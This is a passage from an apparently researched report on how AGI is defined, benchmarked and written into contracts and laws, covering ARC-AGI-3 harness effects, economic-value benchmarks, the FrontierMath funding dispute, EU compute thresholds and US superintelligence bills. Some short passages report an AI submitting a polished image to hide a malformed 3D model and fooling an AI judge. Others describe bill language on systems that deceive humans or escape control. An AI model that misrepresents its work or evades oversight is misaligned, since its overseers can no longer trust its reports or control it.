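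The comparison group has changed too. DeepMind's 2023 grid compares a system with adults who have the relevant skill, while the 2026 framework compares it with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. In a sample of 100 such adults, 20 might be able to write software. A system that programs better than ten of those 20 and all of the other 80 would be at the 50th percentile of programmers, which is "Competent" on the grid, and at the 90th percentile of the whole sample.

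The framework sets no threshold that a profile must meet for a system to count as AGI. Its most demanding example is a system at the 99th percentile on all ten faculties, and even then Burnell and colleagues would want further scrutiny before drawing conclusions. The three profiles in the paper describe imaginary systems, because many of the tests did not exist yet. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced a contest with $200,000 in prizes for new tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition, the areas with the largest gaps in testing.

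Researchers must also decide what to test. A modern AI product combines a model with instructions, search tools and sometimes other models. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole product because that is what people use, but they admit that this is like finding someone more intelligent when they have a calculator. If a system can search the internet during a history test, the test no longer measures its memory. They suggest giving the human participants the same tools.

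Both DeepMind's second framework and the 2025 score draw heavily on the study of people. Morris and colleagues had warned in 2023 that a test that measures an ability well in humans may measure something else in a machine. Someone who can repeat a long list of digits probably has a good working memory in general, because people who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others. But a computer program can repeat a million digits without having any other ability. Testing many skills separately reduces this problem, but it doesn't show that a system that does well on the tests will also do well at real work. Burnell and colleagues say that researchers still have to establish that link.

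### Chollet's efficiency of learning

Chollet, then at Google, avoids part of this problem in his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence* by measuring how efficiently a system acquires skills rather than which skills it has. The test tasks should differ from those the system has practised, since otherwise it may only be repeating what it has learned.

Two systems that learn an unfamiliar card game and end up winning equally often have the same skill. But if one needed 20 games and the other 20 million, the quicker learner is more intelligent by Chollet's measure, unless its designers had already built in the strategy of a very similar game. The measure has to allow for such prior knowledge.

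The other proposals treat learning as only one requirement. DeepMind's grid includes learning new skills among the tasks expected of a general system, and its 2026 framework lists learning as one of ten faculties. The 2025 score covers learning mainly under long-term memory storage. A machine that already knew every profession but could learn nothing more might therefore reach a high total, while Chollet would rate it poorly.

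His definition makes sense for judging how a system will cope with a changing world, but it is less suited to a contract or a law. Employers who replace staff with software, and the staff they replace, care what the software can do, regardless of how many examples it needed in training. The definition also has no natural pass mark, because efficiency is a matter of degree. AGI Society reports that ARC Prize, an organisation that tests how efficiently AI systems learn new skills, warns that even a near-perfect score on its latest test would not prove that a system is AGI.

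Efficiency is also hard to calculate exactly in practice, because an evaluator needs to know what a system was built with and what data it was trained on. The developer of a commercial model holds this information and may refuse to share it. Evaluators can instead invent tasks that no model could have been trained on, but they still cannot be certain how similar the training data was to those tasks.

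### Who would apply them

Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026) lists Chollet's learning efficiency and DeepMind's cognitive profile among four incompatible standards for AGI. It argues that the continuing dispute is evidence that AGI has not arrived, because a system that had reached AGI would end the dispute. That doesn't follow, because people could agree on how GPT-6 Astra performs under each standard and still disagree about which standard should define AGI.

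None of the researchers' definitions depends on a company's profits or products. Hendrycks and colleagues reject the $100 billion profit standard reportedly used in the OpenAI–Microsoft contract, arguing that a narrow technology such as the iPhone can also earn billions. The proposals differ in who wrote them and in how much they leave unspecified.

| Proposal | Authors' employers | Pass mark for AGI | Who applies it |
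|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues, 2023 | Google DeepMind | A level on "most" tasks, with no figure | Not specified |
| Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025 | 30 universities, nonprofits and companies | 100 percent | Anyone |
| Burnell and colleagues, 2026 | Google DeepMind | None | Evaluators, with an outside audit of tasks and results |
| Chollet, 2019 | Google | None | Not specified |

The 2025 definition has the most independent authorship. Its lead author works at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and others are at universities including Berkeley, Oxford, Stanford and MIT. Some work for smaller AI companies or for LG's research arm, but none lists OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Anthropic or Meta as an employer. The acknowledgements name no funder. The listed employers don't show who holds shares in an AI company or advises one, and one author, Eric Schmidt, used to run Google. The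 group is less international than its size suggests. No author lists an employer in mainland China, Latin America or Africa, and by the paper's own account, its examples are specific to English.

The two DeepMind proposals come from a less independent source, and a developer that writes its own measure of AGI can favour its strengths without falsifying results. A company with an excellent video model, for instance, would gain from giving more weight to vision. DeepMind has limited this danger by publishing its reasoning, asking outsiders to build tests and calling for independent audits. But an auditor can confirm that a system beats 70 percent of people at reasoning without settling whether 70 percent is enough, and the framework does not say who should decide that.

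Anyone can calculate a score using the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, so no single company controls the decision, but nobody's score carries more weight than anyone else's. If Northlight's grader reports 100 percent and Harbour's reports 97, the paper has no procedure for choosing between them. The same is true of the other definitions. Researchers can define AGI and describe the evidence for it, but they cannot make a determination that binds a company or a government. A binding determination requires a contract or a law that names someone to decide.

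Such a contract would also have to specify who may revise the definition. DeepMind calls its list of faculties a starting point and expects to change it, and the 2025 method allows graders to adopt better tests as they appear. Both are good scientific practice, but under Northlight's contract, a harder memory test published after signing could disqualify a system that had previously counted as AGI, even if the contract's wording stayed the same.

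## Tests run by outsiders, and tests run by developers

When a contract defines AGI, someone still has to choose the tasks, run the system and score the results. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on a set of puzzle games with one piece of connecting software and 99.9 percent with another. If Northlight and Harbour had set their AGI threshold at 85 percent on those games, whether Harbour kept its licence would have depended on the choice of software.

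### The AGI Society's comparison

After Greg Brockman and Jensen Huang said that AGI had arrived, the AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal on the subject, looked for evidence that Astra qualified. It ran no tests of its own. Its comparison, dated 10 September 2026, lists tests that researchers have proposed since Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, and gives any public evidence for each.

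The tests on the list vary widely. To pass the Lovelace Test, a machine must create something that its designers cannot explain. The coffee test, named after Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, requires a robot to make coffee in a stranger's kitchen, and the robot student test requires a machine to earn a degree. Many of the listed tests had no result for Astra. For the imitation game and the Lovelace Test, the society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models.

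Most of the scores it did find came from OpenAI. Astra solved 97.6 percent of the problems in the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of research-level mathematics. It scored 72.6 percent on a test of operating a computer and 41.4 percent on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows. People could cite different scores from this list to argue for or against calling Astra AGI.

The society also distinguished Astra from OpenAI's other systems. Within days of the claims, OpenAI announced a proof on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model had found the proof, and Astra then converted it into a form a computer could check. The discovery is therefore evidence about OpenAI's abilities, not Astra's. This distinction would also matter under the OpenAI–Microsoft contract, which defined AGI as a single system.

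A comparison like this cannot establish whether Astra is AGI, because it has no rule for combining the tests. The more robot tests it included, the further from AGI Astra would look.

One entry does have a pass mark. At the end of 2024 Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, who used to advise OpenAI on its readiness for AGI, agreed on ten tasks for a bet about what AI would be able to do by the end of 2027. They treated success at eight or more as strong evidence of generality. Seven of the tasks are things that a capable person or professional might do:

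- follow the plot of a new film
- answer questions about a new novel
- write short biographies without inventing facts
- learn a new video game within minutes or hours
- write a persuasive legal brief that cites only real cases
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description
- turn written mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

The other three are to write a book worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, write a screenplay worthy of an Oscar and make a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize. A system that did only the first seven would miss the threshold by one, so to pass it must also do at least one thing that almost no human could do. This makes the test much stricter than "eight out of ten" sounds. The test would also need judges with good taste to decide whether a screenplay deserves an Oscar, whereas a clerk can check whether a brief cites real cases.

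### ARC-AGI-3, with two harnesses

Astra's two very different scores were on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) made up of puzzle games. It comes from ARC Prize, which François Chollet co-founded. The games have no instructions, so a player has to explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, people can solve all of them. ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play, and set the human baseline for each level at the median number of actions among those who finished it. The score compares the number of actions a model takes with that baseline, which puts Chollet's idea of efficient learning into practice.

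Early scores on ARC-AGI-3 were very low. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports 0.43 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8 percent, and the company suspected that the score was being lowered by the harness, the software and rules through which a model takes a benchmark.

ARC Prize's standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) objected that the harness discarded a model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game afresh each time. The harness also cut the oldest part of a game's record once the record passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI switched on two settings that it uses in its own products, one that keeps the reasoning and one that summarises a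 long history instead of cutting it. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and it produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester would have scored 48 percent.

When Astra came out, ARC Prize tested it both with the standard harness and with an adapter that used OpenAI's memory features. It repeated the test at six levels of reasoning effort.

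| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Adapter with OpenAI's memory features |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The two famous numbers are the best results in each column, and they come from different effort levels. The harness makes a difference of about 36 points at maximum effort and about 80 at low effort. Using the adapter was also cheaper. A run at maximum effort cost $17,332 with it and $26,098 without it.

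ARC Prize chose the standard harness to compare models under identical conditions, in which each model must select which notes to keep. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games this way. The adapter measures how well a model does with the memory features its developer built. OpenAI designed those features and had argued publicly for using them. ARC Prize now reports both scores.

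There are good arguments for testing both with and without the adapter. A person playing a game remembers why they made their last move, so testing with the adapter is closer to the conditions in which people set the baseline. It is also closer to testing what customers buy. But if every developer brings its own memory system, the test compares products rather than models. Testers also cannot read the reasoning that OpenAI's system carries from one move to the next.

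OpenAI's presentation of the result is harder to defend. The launch table in its *GPT-6 Astra* lists Astra at 99.9 percent, Sol at 7.8 percent and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at 30.2 percent. According to a footnote, Astra ran with OpenAI's harness. Sol ran with the standard one, so the apparent gain of 92 points reflects both a better model and a more helpful harness. With the standard harness for both models, the gain was 55 points.

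That is still a large improvement, and The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, overcorrects by attributing the result to the harness alone. Sol had the same two settings in July but reached only 38.3 percent on the public games. With the adapter, Astra at maximum effort beat the human baseline on 96 percent of levels and needed about half as many actions on average. ARC Prize admitted it had been wrong to expect this measure to keep separating people from machines.

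In line with its earlier warning, it still declined to call Astra AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, which much of life lacks. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher quoted in Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here*, made a similar objection. He said the games measure how well a system adapts to new problems, which is one part of intelligence, and that there will probably never be a single test for something general.

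OpenAI's launch announcement left out ARC Prize's caution about the score. It quotes Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize calling Astra the best model the group had ever tested and giving the 96 percent figure without mentioning the harness. A developer can quote an outside tester's praise and omit its qualifications, even when the tester has published them all.

### Two measures of economically valuable work

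Two benchmarks are meant to measure the "economically valuable work" in OpenAI's charter. In February 2026 the best score was 74 percent on one and 4 percent on the other. Brand and Burnham (2026) compared them in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, written for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | OpenAI | Center for AI Safety and Scale AI |
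| Tasks | 1,320, written by experts in 44 occupations | 240 real projects from the freelance site Upwork |
| Typical result | Reports, spreadsheets and emails | 3D models, video, audio and designs |
| Average time for a professional | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| Tasks open to the public | 220 | 10 |
| Best score, autumn 2025 | Just under 50% | 2.5% |
| Best score, February 2026 | 74% | 4% |

In both benchmarks, human experts compare an AI's work with a professional's. GDPval's score is the share of tasks on which the AI wins or ties. The Remote Labor Index counts a project as automated if a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the professional's. A majority of three evaluators decides this, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. For GDPval, OpenAI began with the nine industries that add most to American output and picked occupations that people do largely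 on computers. The Remote Labor Index excludes physical work and anything that involves dealing with clients.

When OpenAI launched GDPval in September 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 came first, ahead of OpenAI's own GPT-5. That result makes it unlikely that OpenAI rigged the test in its own favour. The choice of tasks could still favour the industry as a whole, because chatbots were already good at producing office documents. The Remote Labor Index also has interested parties behind it. Scale AI, which helped create the index, sells data to AI developers, and Meta owns about half of the company.

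Most of the gap came from the kind of work, because models in 2025 were much better with text than with pictures, sound or 3D shapes. Scale's analysis of the failed projects found that almost half had amateur-quality work and more than a third were incomplete. Brand and Burnham also mention longer tasks as a reason, but the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* later found that the models' success rate did not fall on tasks that took humans longer.

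Differences in instructions may also have played a part. Windfall Trust's *Brief #1* argues that GDPval's detailed instructions make its tasks easier than the vague briefs that freelancers receive. Brand and Burnham see less of a difference, since both benchmarks give the AI everything it needs and nothing else.

Scores on the Remote Labor Index depend partly on the harness, meaning the time, software and other support a model is given. In the first round, models had one hour for each project and little of the right software. By July 2026 the Center for AI Safety was giving them up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second AI agent to criticise the work before submission. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 then automated 15.8 percent of the projects, almost four times the previous record. Both the model and the better conditions contributed to that rise, but the published scores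 do not separate their effects.

Scores have since risen again. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports a score of 41.3 percent for that model on the Remote Labor Index in November 2026, compared with 21.3 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8 percent for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI left its own test, GDPval, out of its launch tables for Astra, as developers are free to do.

Artificial Analysis (2026), an outside company that tests AI models, maintains a version of GDPval called GDPval-AA, which uses the 220 public tasks. Fable 5 led it in June with a rating of 1932. The ratings work like chess ratings and are based on an AI judge's comparisons between pairs of models. The comparisons include no human work, so the ratings don't measure how close any model is to a professional. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Opus 5.5 was ahead of Fable 5.2 on GDPval-AA in November.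 On the Remote Labor Index, however, Fable 5.2 scored nearly twice as much as Opus 5.5. A contract that gave a bonus for the better model at "economically valuable work" would therefore pay out differently depending on which test it named.

AI judges are risky for any test with a pass mark. The Center for AI Safety built one and adjusted it until it agreed with human evaluators about older models. The judge then gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9 percent, though humans had given it 6.25 percent. For one project, GPT-5.5 had submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, but its 3D model was a malformed lump. Anyone who opened the 3D file could see this, but an AI judge that handles such software badly may not open it. The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it is useful for comparing models.

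Even a perfect score on both benchmarks would not meet the charter's definition. Each task is self-contained, with one set of instructions and no follow-up questions. Brand and Burnham expect high scores to mean that people delegate more tasks, not that whole jobs disappear. Epoch has since run a test that is closer to a job. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gave AI models tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65 percent of the available marks. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) then tested the newest models and found that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Partial credit can make a system look closer to replacing people than it is, because an employer may well reject a report that earns two-thirds of the marks.

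### The FrontierMath dispute

Epoch has also faced questions about its independence. In 2024 it built the FrontierMath benchmark with the help of dozens of mathematicians, who wrote original problems and kept them secret. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its model o3 had solved about 25 percent of them. No earlier model had solved more than 2 percent. Epoch disclosed only after that announcement that OpenAI had funded the benchmark. OpenAI also had access to a large fraction of the problems and solutions. Many of the mathematicians had not known who was paying for their work.

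Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's leaders, responded in January 2025 that Epoch's contract had stopped it from disclosing OpenAI's role until around the time of the o3 launch, and that Epoch should have bargained harder for the right to tell its contributors. OpenAI had promised verbally not to train its models on the problems, and Epoch would hold some problems back from OpenAI to check its results.

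In April 2025 Epoch tested the public version of o3, which scored about 10 percent. This does not show that OpenAI cheated, because the public model was not the one from December, and Epoch pointed out that OpenAI might have used a stronger harness, more computing time or a different selection of problems.

Access to the solutions can't explain the high scores of 2026, because a competitor's model also scored high. OpenAI's launch table for Astra lists a score of 87.8 percent on the hardest tier for Anthropic's Fable 5.1. In early 2025, though, outsiders judging whether o3's score was real had to rely on a verbal agreement between a tester and the company that had paid it.

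### What an independent test needs

Independent testing is expensive. ARC Prize's twelve runs of Astra cost between about $17,000 and $50,000 each. The Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 up to $150 of computing for each project, or as much as $36,000 for all 240, before paying any human evaluators. Developers are the obvious source of funding. If they do pay, FrontierMath suggests that, at a minimum, the tester should name its funder before the first result and the funder should not see the answers.

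Keeping a test's tasks secret makes it less likely that models have already seen them. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains that the ARC Prize group reports top scores only on tasks it has not published. Prior exposure was also a concern in OpenAI's own cybersecurity tests, where Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because having seen those flaws before might have helped Astra, OpenAI built a second version from flaws that had come to light in the previous three months, and Astra scored 39 percent. The newer flaws may have been harder, but the first score alone would have given a very different idea of the model's ability.

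Test questions are hard to keep secret from the developer of a commercial model, because they pass through the developer's computers when the model answers them. One remedy is to write new tasks each time. *How to test for artificial general intelligence* proposes letting a judge design any task without revealing it in advance. This makes it harder to train for the test, but also harder to compare the results of systems that faced different judges.

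A tester also needs access to the model, which the developer or a government can withdraw. In 2026 the US government restricted Fable 5 after evaluators had finished 218 of the 240 projects in the Remote Labor Index. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reported a provisional score of 16.1 percent, which would have fallen to 14.6 percent if the model had failed the remaining 22. Artificial Analysis could test the same model before its release only because Anthropic shared it. Testers who depend on such access have a reason to stay on good terms with the developer, and they cannot test a model that a company keeps private, such as the one that found OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof.

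The test conditions have to stay the same for everyone, and they include how refusals are scored as well as the harness. Fable 5 refuses some scientific questions for safety reasons, and Anthropic lets customers send these to an older model instead. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports two scores from the testing company Vals AI on a set of graduate-level science questions. Fable 5 got 93.18 percent and came second when the older model answered the questions it refused, but it got 55.56 percent and came 94th when refusals counted as failures. Either rule is defensible, but a contract would have to specify one before anyone knew the scores.

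Finally, outsiders need to be able to read the rules. Epoch now reviews other groups' benchmarks, and Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported its verdicts on eight of them in October. One was sound enough to be labelled "Verified", three were "Flawed", and four were labelled "Not enough info" because they had not published enough to be judged. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* gives the benchmark of that name the same label as those four, although the benchmark probably comes closer to real paid work than most of its rivals.

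The rules should also cover what happens when a test becomes too easy to be useful. OpenAI's scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 1 percent to 99.9 percent over three models, helped by the change of harness, and ARC Prize is already working on what to test next. If Northlight and Harbour signed a ten-year licence that named one benchmark, they would probably need a new benchmark long before the licence ended, so it would have to name someone to choose the replacement.

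## How laws define advanced AI

Most lawmakers have avoided both benchmarks and the term AGI. A law usually has to last more than ten years, and a benchmark written into it would soon need replacing. The binding rules in the European Union, California and New York depend mainly on how much computing power a developer used to train a model, and sometimes on the developer's revenue. Some American bills do specify a level of intelligence, but the most prominent ones have not passed.

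### General-purpose models in the EU

The EU AI Act of 2024 regulates general-purpose AI models. Springlex's *Article 51 Classification of general-purpose AI models* reproduces the Act's definition, under which such a model "displays significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", and can be built into other companies' products. The definition excludes models that a developer uses only for research or prototypes before putting them on the market.

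The Act's definition is close to the everyday description of AGI, except that it does not compare the model with people. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Demis Hassabis, who disagree about what AGI requires, could both accept this definition, so European lawmakers could regulate the models without settling that disagreement.

"Significant generality" still calls for judgement, so the European Commission, the EU's executive, issued guidelines in July 2025. They give a rule of thumb based on floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can produce language, or make images or video from text. But a model that can only transcribe speech is too narrow to count, however much computing its training took.

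Stricter duties apply to general-purpose models "with systemic risk". These are models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has such abilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. According to the copy of the guidelines published by PPC Land (2025), the developer must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, and report serious incidents.

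The Act's definition is therefore based on abilities, and the compute threshold is a quick test for them. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has crossed the threshold or will cross it. The developer may still argue that the model lacks high-impact capabilities, but the Commission decides.

### Counting the operations

Engineers usually estimate the computing used in training with a short formula:

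training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts, and tokens are the short pieces of text, often parts of words, that the model learns from. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Estimated FLOP | Over the EU's 10^25? | Over California's 10^26? |
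|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 billion | 15 trillion | 9 × 10^24 | No | No |
| 100 billion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| 500 billion | 30 trillion | 9 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| 500 billion | 40 trillion | 1.2 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |

A model with 100 billion parameters crosses the EU's threshold after training on about 16.7 trillion tokens. Its abilities don't change in any special way at that point, and a developer that wanted to avoid the extra duties could stop at 16 trillion.

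The formula overestimates training compute if someone counts every parameter in a model that uses only some of them for each token, as many large models do. A model with a trillion parameters that uses 50 billion at a time needs about 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train on 20 trillion tokens, which is below the EU's threshold. Using the full trillion in the formula would give 1.2 × 10^26, twenty times as much, and put the model above both thresholds. The lower figure is correct because the law counts the operations the computers actually performed.

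The EU's threshold applies to the "cumulative" computing used for training, so a developer must count later training stages, such as practice on automatically graded problems. The threshold does not account for improvements made without training, such as the harness settings that raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3.

### Who can change the EU's threshold

Under *Article 51* of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can also classify a model below the threshold if its abilities or impact are equivalent to those of models with high-impact capabilities. The Commission may do so on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from a scientific panel. An annex lists what it should consider, including the model's size, its benchmark results and how many businesses use it.

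The Commission selects the experts on the scientific panel, who must be independent of AI developers. A qualified alert is a formal warning with reasons. Unlike the expert panel in the OpenAI–Microsoft contract, the EU's panel can issue one about a model whose developer has said nothing. But it can't make the determination itself, and the Commission may disagree with it.

The European Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, a rule that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. The Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that updates should keep the threshold focused on the most advanced models. At the time, training a model with 10^25 FLOP cost tens of millions of euros, and only a handful of companies had done it.

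Developers now have far more computing power. The 100,000 GPUs that trained GPT-6 Astra would pass 10^25 FLOP in less than three days and 10^26 in about a month if each performed 400 trillion useful operations a second, a cautious assumption for recent hardware.

Raising the threshold to keep up might move a 2024 model out of the stricter category even though its capabilities had not changed. One reason to accept this, according to the European Commission, is that society may adapt to more advanced models. That is plausible for a model that finds flaws in software, because companies can repair them, but less convincing for a model that helps people make biological weapons, because defences against those may not have improved.

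### California and New York

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, covers "frontier models", which the law firm Goodwin (2025) describes as broadly trained, adaptable models that took more than 10^26 operations to train. That threshold is ten times the EU's. A developer comes under the law as soon as it starts training such a model.

California's heaviest duties apply only if the developer and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, according to the National Law Review. Like the $100 billion profit standard in the OpenAI–Microsoft contract, this threshold depends on sales, but California uses it to spare small companies paperwork, not to measure what an AI system can do. This leaves a gap, because a start-up with no sales could raise $5 billion from investors and train the world's most capable model under the lighter duties.

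The law addresses catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the bill requires developers to explain whether and how they manage such risks, but does not prescribe standards for what they disclose. The legislature decided which companies the law covers and left them to choose how to measure danger.

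California's Department of Technology reviews the definitions every year and can recommend changes, but only the legislature can make them. According to the law firm ZwillGen, one aim is to keep the definitions in line with federal or international usage, much as the EU based its definition of an "AI system" on the OECD's. ZwillGen also says the law acknowledges possible dangers from smaller systems but leaves them to future legislation. California officials, unlike the European Commission, cannot extend the rules to a model that falls below the threshold.

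New York's legislature passed its own law, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. That version covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of computing to train. Distilled models, which are trained on the output of a stronger model, can inherit much of its ability with a small fraction of the computing, so the Act also covered those that cost more than $5 million. The definition changed substantially before any developer had to comply with it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act that December, after she and legislators agreed on amendments that brought it closer to California's law, including a $500 million revenue threshold.

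### Bills that name a level of intelligence

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would make it a crime to build AI above a certain level of intelligence. Their early summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, described superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. The summary also included any system able to plan and carry out the "disempowerment of humanity".

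The wording had changed by the time they introduced the bill three weeks later. A system now had to beat people in most domains or tasks, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). A system that only matched people, which many researchers would call AGI, would have been superintelligence under the summary but not under this part of the bill. A 2025 U.S. Senate bill also set the level low. Legisletter's *S. 2938* says the bill is concerned with autonomous systems that match or exceed human cognition across most domains and might rewrite themselves to escape control. The bill would have the government test advanced systems and would help Congress judge whether they could become superintelligent.

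Politicians also disagree on what "superintelligence" means. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that President Trump said he would call AI "superintelligence" because "artificial" makes it sound fake. By that usage, a ban on superintelligence would ban all AI, so the bill's definition has to specify what is banned.

"Most domains or tasks" is as vague as "most economically valuable work" in OpenAI's charter. The vagueness matters more here because a person who breaks this law could go to prison for up to 20 years, while a company that misreads a contract may lose money. American courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague for people to know what it forbids. A defendant whose system beat people at 55 percent of the tasks on one list and 45 percent on another would have a good argument that this law is too vague.

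The bill also bans systems with "precursor" traits, meaning any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. It lists six, among them the capacity to:

- automate AI research or greatly accelerate it
- hack into computers
- help people design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- deceive humans
- modify its own functions.

One trait is enough. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy such a system, even for use inside a company.

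Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that the bill would outlaw systems that companies already use. Its best evidence comes from the bill's sponsors, who said in their own press release that current models can hack into computers and automate research to build smarter AI. It also cites METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, which estimated that Anthropic's models were recently improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, mostly because the company used AI in its research. People could argue about whether that "greatly" accelerates research, but the bill does not require acceleration if a system can automate the work.

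OpenAI's own "critical" cybersecurity rating for GPT-6 Astra supports the objection, and prosecutors would need little other evidence. The trait of deceiving humans could cover even more systems, since a chatbot that can bluff in a card game has some capacity to deceive.

The sponsors might say that they mean to cover current systems. Sanders told reporters that if the industry's leaders admit they are losing control, it is irresponsible to let them make their products more advanced. Nobody can safely test whether a system can overpower humanity, so a ban that applied only to finished superintelligence could come too late. That is a good reason to act on earlier signs. But Casar said that the bill would not pause all AI, and he hoped for medical breakthroughs. To ban the dangerous systems and keep the useful ones, the bill would need to say how well a system must hack or deceive before the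 ban applies.

Some employees of AI companies support the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind quoted in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026). The head of the Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns on AI risks, praised the sponsors but wanted "a more measured approach", so better definitions might satisfy the group. ITIF (2026), a technology think tank, objects to the ban itself. It called a ban on advances in AI "a profound mistake" that would hold back medicine, science and productivity.

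Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" that would deal only with recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs better AI. Such a bill would have to define the term, which, according to Reason, the current bill uses once and never defines.

The ban's sponsors would also pause work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had enough staff and clear rules. The EU uses the same threshold to require more testing and reporting, but under this bill the developer would have to stop. A cautiously low threshold may suit a reporting duty but be far too low for a ban.

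Congress has used the term AGI itself in defence policy. *S. 2604* (Rounds, 2025) would have required the Secretary of Defense to set up an Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee by April 2026. Lawmakers later included an AI Futures Steering Committee in the annual defence act. Such committees study possible developments and give advice without changing developers' rights, so a loose definition of AGI is enough for them.

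### Regulators that would judge danger

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three other bills, none of which depends on whether a system is as intelligent as a person. Each would create a regulator in the US Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but they differ in who would test a model and what the government would have to decide.

| Bill | Who would test models | What the government would decide |
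|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | Whether to block a dangerous model, with no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Whether to approve each advanced model before its release |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | What the safety standards are, and whether to block a model that seems unacceptably dangerous |

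A legislature still has to say which models such a law covers. After that, the definition of acceptable risk would have the most influence. The SAFE AI Act gives the government the most control over that definition. Under FRONTIER, more would depend on the outside testers' methods, and a developer that could choose its own tester would have some influence over the result. MONITOR would leave the final decision to officials, though they would rely on evidence others had gathered.

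The SAFE AI Act would also let CAISI, the government's centre for testing AI, limit "the rate of growth in capabilities". CAISI would have to choose a way to measure capability, and would face all the usual problems with benchmarks. For example, Astra's gain over GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3 was either 92 or 55 points, depending on the harness. If the limit were 60 points, a developer would want CAISI to use the harness that gave 55.

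In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), published by her office, Rep. Sara Jacobs argues that "no industry gets to police itself" and describes the bill she is sponsoring as "built to adapt as the technology changes". An agency can revise a test faster than Congress can amend a law. Most of the bill's measures would start only after 18 months, though the government would have emergency powers to halt a model almost immediately. Hashim and colleagues consider the 18-month delay the bill's biggest problem.

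### Lobbying over definitions and powers

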